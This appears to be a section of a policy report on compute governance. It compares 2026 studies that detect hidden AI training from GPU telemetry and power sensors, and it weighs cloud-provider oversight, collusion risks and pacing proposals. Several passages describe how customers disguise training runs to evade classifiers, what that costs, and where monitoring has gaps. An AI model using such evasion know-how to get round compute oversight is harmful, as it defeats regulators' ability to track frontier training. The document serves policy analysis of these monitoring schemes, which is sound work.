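When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence came from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Classifiers had told ten types of AI model apart in those jobs with 95% accuracy. Heim's team warned that a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator, and that real customers' work would vary more. Four studies in 2026 came closer to testing what regulators care about, including whether a customer could hide training.

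In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled once a second nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip and recorded the chip running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, for five seconds at a time.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a sensor on one H200 GPU, but recorded only permitted work in advance and treated anything unfamiliar as suspicious. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre.

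| Study | Scale | When nobody hides training | When somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip | 98.2% of work classified correctly | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip, 1,610 recordings | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% of the hardest kind detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |
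| Kimpson | One chip, 23.4 hours | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes detected |

A classifier with 98% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of work that was not training. Suppose a provider uses it to check 10,000 jobs that customers have declared are not training, and ten of them really are. The provider would catch all or nearly all of the ten but also flag about 306 jobs that were not training, so only 3% of its alarms would be right. If it first used its invoices to pick out the 100 largest jobs and checked only those, it would have about three false alarms and could telephone each customer.

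The low figures for disguised training come from deliberately difficult tests. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, the person hiding the training had studied how an earlier version of the classifier worked. After the researchers trained the classifier on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time, but a new one could still go undetected.

Hiding a training run also costs money. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The only method that seriously weakened the simulated data-centre meter needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a small model equally well. If the same increase applied to the $26 million run in the earlier example, hiding it would cost another $24 million to $69 million. That would probably deter a business, but a government that badly wanted the model might pay.

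None of the studies measured a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight, and Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At the measured rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 4,000 chips would produce about 450 an hour, so a monitor would have to combine their signals. The results also aren't fully independent, because Kimpson worked on two of the studies and both sensor tests used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes the developers of such tools as a small group of engineers.

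### Whose readings to trust

A cloud provider can rely on a chip's own readings when it rents out a virtual machine, because it controls the underlying software and can take the readings itself. If it rents out a bare-metal server, the customer controls all the software on the machine and might report false readings. The provider would then have to depend more on the network and electricity supply, which it still controls. This is a serious limitation because large AI customers often have whole machines to themselves.

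If a government doesn't trust the provider, Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need chips whose readings the owner can't alter. The outside sensors don't require such chips, but inspectors would need access to the building and probably a continuing presence there.

Kimpson's method also depends on a good recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle periods, which made the mistake obvious. But the monitor could miss hidden training, with no sign of a fault, when the recording contained training. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure what the chips were doing during the recording.

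Even a perfect detector of training would leave some legal questions open. The November 2026 rule exempts recommender systems, but these classifiers are not designed to distinguish them from other models, such as those that write computer code. To find out which model a customer is training, or on what data, a provider currently has to look at the customer's code or files, which providers promise not to do without permission or a legal order.

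Confidential computing may eventually help, using a sealed area on some newer chips that even the data centre's owner can't look into. A customer could use it to prove one fact, such as that its model had gone through a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered the technique promising but unproven for this purpose. It would also keep a provider from inspecting a customer it suspected, though the provider could still count chip-hours.

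### What a provider can stop

A provider can easily close an account, as happened to Nayara. It can also pause one job, reduce the number of chips a customer can use, or refuse to start a very large job until the customer shows that it has notified the government. It can block one model without affecting the rest of the account only if it can see the customer's code.

A customer that has already downloaded its finished model can run it elsewhere after a provider closes its account. A thief who has copied the model can also run it elsewhere, which is why Heim and colleagues count security as one of the four roles of cloud providers. They judged that a careful customer of a careful provider was well protected against opportunistic hackers but almost certainly not against a state's best hackers.

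A provider also needs a legal basis to act. Its contract may allow it to cut off a customer that breaks the terms of service, but Heim and colleagues thought that the US government would need new powers to make providers halt training runs. Export law provides only part of that authority. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that the Senate's version of the bill would cover IaaS but miss customers who train models on managed platforms. The provider supplies more of the software on those platforms, so it could probably see more of what customers do.

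### Work that a provider cannot see

A provider measures only what happens on its own machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that newer methods make it more feasible to split a training run among several cloud companies, and that detecting this will be difficult unless the companies share information. It is uncertain how likely anyone is to split a run this way. Sharing information would be awkward because the companies compete, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their customers.

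Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers would find it hard to avoid a compute threshold by splitting their work among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for the largest existing model, a developer would need more than ten providers, each with a great deal of capacity, to stay under it at every one. This argument holds only while the threshold keeps pace with the largest models, and a threshold written into law stays the same as chips get faster and more companies rent them out.

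When customers rent chips through a reseller, the cloud provider can't see who is using them, so it can't add up how much each of the reseller's customers has used. It can still measure the chips' power use and might notice a large training run.

Privately owned clusters, such as those that Google and Meta use for their own work, are a larger gap. Regulators can find these data centres from satellite images and their enormous electricity use, but this does not show what is being trained there, and when the developer owns the chips there is no outside provider to ask.

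The largest uncertainty is whether big training runs will stay as important as they were when researchers proposed these schemes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and running a model may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer or by adapting it with some modest further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small deployments in different places may together use as much compute as one large one, with none big enough to attract attention.

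Compute accounting would remain more reliable than training detection under these conditions, because a chip-hour counts the same whatever the customer does with it. But a government would have to lower its thresholds to catch smaller projects, and the lower thresholds would also cover many more ordinary customers. Egan and Heim's scheme excludes the running of finished models.

### Providers with a stake in the result

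Heim and colleagues thought a provider and a developer would have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports if they belonged to the same company or had close financial ties, as Amazon and Anthropic do, because both profit from rapid progress. The paper recommends extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on such partnerships under competition law. It also suggests licensing providers and inspecting them at short notice.

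Even an honest provider might not look as hard as a regulator would like. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their classifier has an adjustable threshold. A regulator searching for secret training runs would want it set to catch all of them, while a provider would want to avoid bothering good customers. If the law let providers choose the threshold, they would probably pick one that raises fewer alarms.

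Inspectors would need something to compare a provider's reports with. Order 14110 required owners of the largest clusters to declare each cluster's location and computing power, but that duty ended with the order. A register of chip sales could serve the same purpose. If a manufacturer had delivered 50,000 chips to a company that declared only 30,000, an inspector would know to ask about the rest.

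The leading laboratories' move to several suppliers makes their reports harder to falsify. When OpenAI depended almost entirely on Microsoft, the two companies held nearly all the records. Now a regulator could compare OpenAI's own figures with invoices from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and a false report would need more companies to take part. But none of the five can see all of OpenAI's work.

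### Overseeing chips, clouds or developers

A government could instead put the main duties on chip makers or on AI developers. The table compares what each kind of company can do.

| | Chip maker | Cloud provider | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | Who buys its chips | Who rents them, for how long, and perhaps for what type of work | What a model is for, its data and its test results |
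| What it can stop | Future deliveries | A customer's work, at once | The training or release of a model |
| Main weakness | Little control after delivery | Misses privately owned chips | Has to report on itself |

A few chip makers supply nearly every AI developer outside China and many inside it, so they are the best point at which to control who obtains computing power. But they know little about how customers use it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would have built-in meters and could confirm that a report came from the hardware. Such chips would also work in privately owned data centres. However, the millions of chips already installed would still lack these meters, and foreign buyers might object to having American meters in their machines.

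Developers know the most, since only they can explain why they are training a model, what it can do and how they have tested it. California's SB 53 places its duties on them, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state carries out the law will matter in the rest of the United States and abroad. A developer's duties apply whether it rents chips or owns them, so regulating developers covers Google and Meta. It works less well when the government doesn't know a developer exists or has no jurisdiction over it.

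Cloud providers are most useful for noticing an unknown customer that suddenly rents thousands of chips and, if the provider is American, for acting against a developer in another country. For a well-known American developer, they mainly provide a second set of figures.

How much trouble an American rule causes foreign customers depends on whether it covers chips, cloud services or advanced AI developers. A chip rule can delay the Jakarta company's provider while the provider waits for a licence. A cloud rule might make the company answer questions about its owners, and a law for advanced AI developers would probably not affect it.

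### The 2026 proposals to slow AI down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The proposals that followed call this "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) defines pacing as influencing when developers create AI above a given level of capability. Any such limit requires a way to find out what developers are doing with their chips, so cloud companies seem well placed to help.

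The main proposals rely on AI developers and outside auditors or evaluators rather than cloud providers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also focuses on developers in his outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for outside testing and for evaluators inside developers' laboratories.

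*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Each company would log the chip-hours, purpose and user of every job, then shift computing away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, such research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%.

Cloud companies could still strengthen these schemes. Lifland argues that the basic way to cheat is to do forbidden work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring. If a developer's log showed 90 million chip-hours and its cloud providers had billed it for 100 million, the auditor would know that some chip-hours were missing from the log. The providers could also help check how much of the total went to serving customers, if classification works as well on large clusters as it has in tests.

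Cloud providers could not check the division that matters most to Dean and Larsen, between research to make a model more capable and research to make it safer. Both can involve the same kind of training on the same chips, and their power readings would look much alike. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to examine the developer's code and talk to its staff.

Dean and Larsen accept that a determined company could evade basic logging, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error for a company with as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would be about 100,000 H100 equivalents. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.
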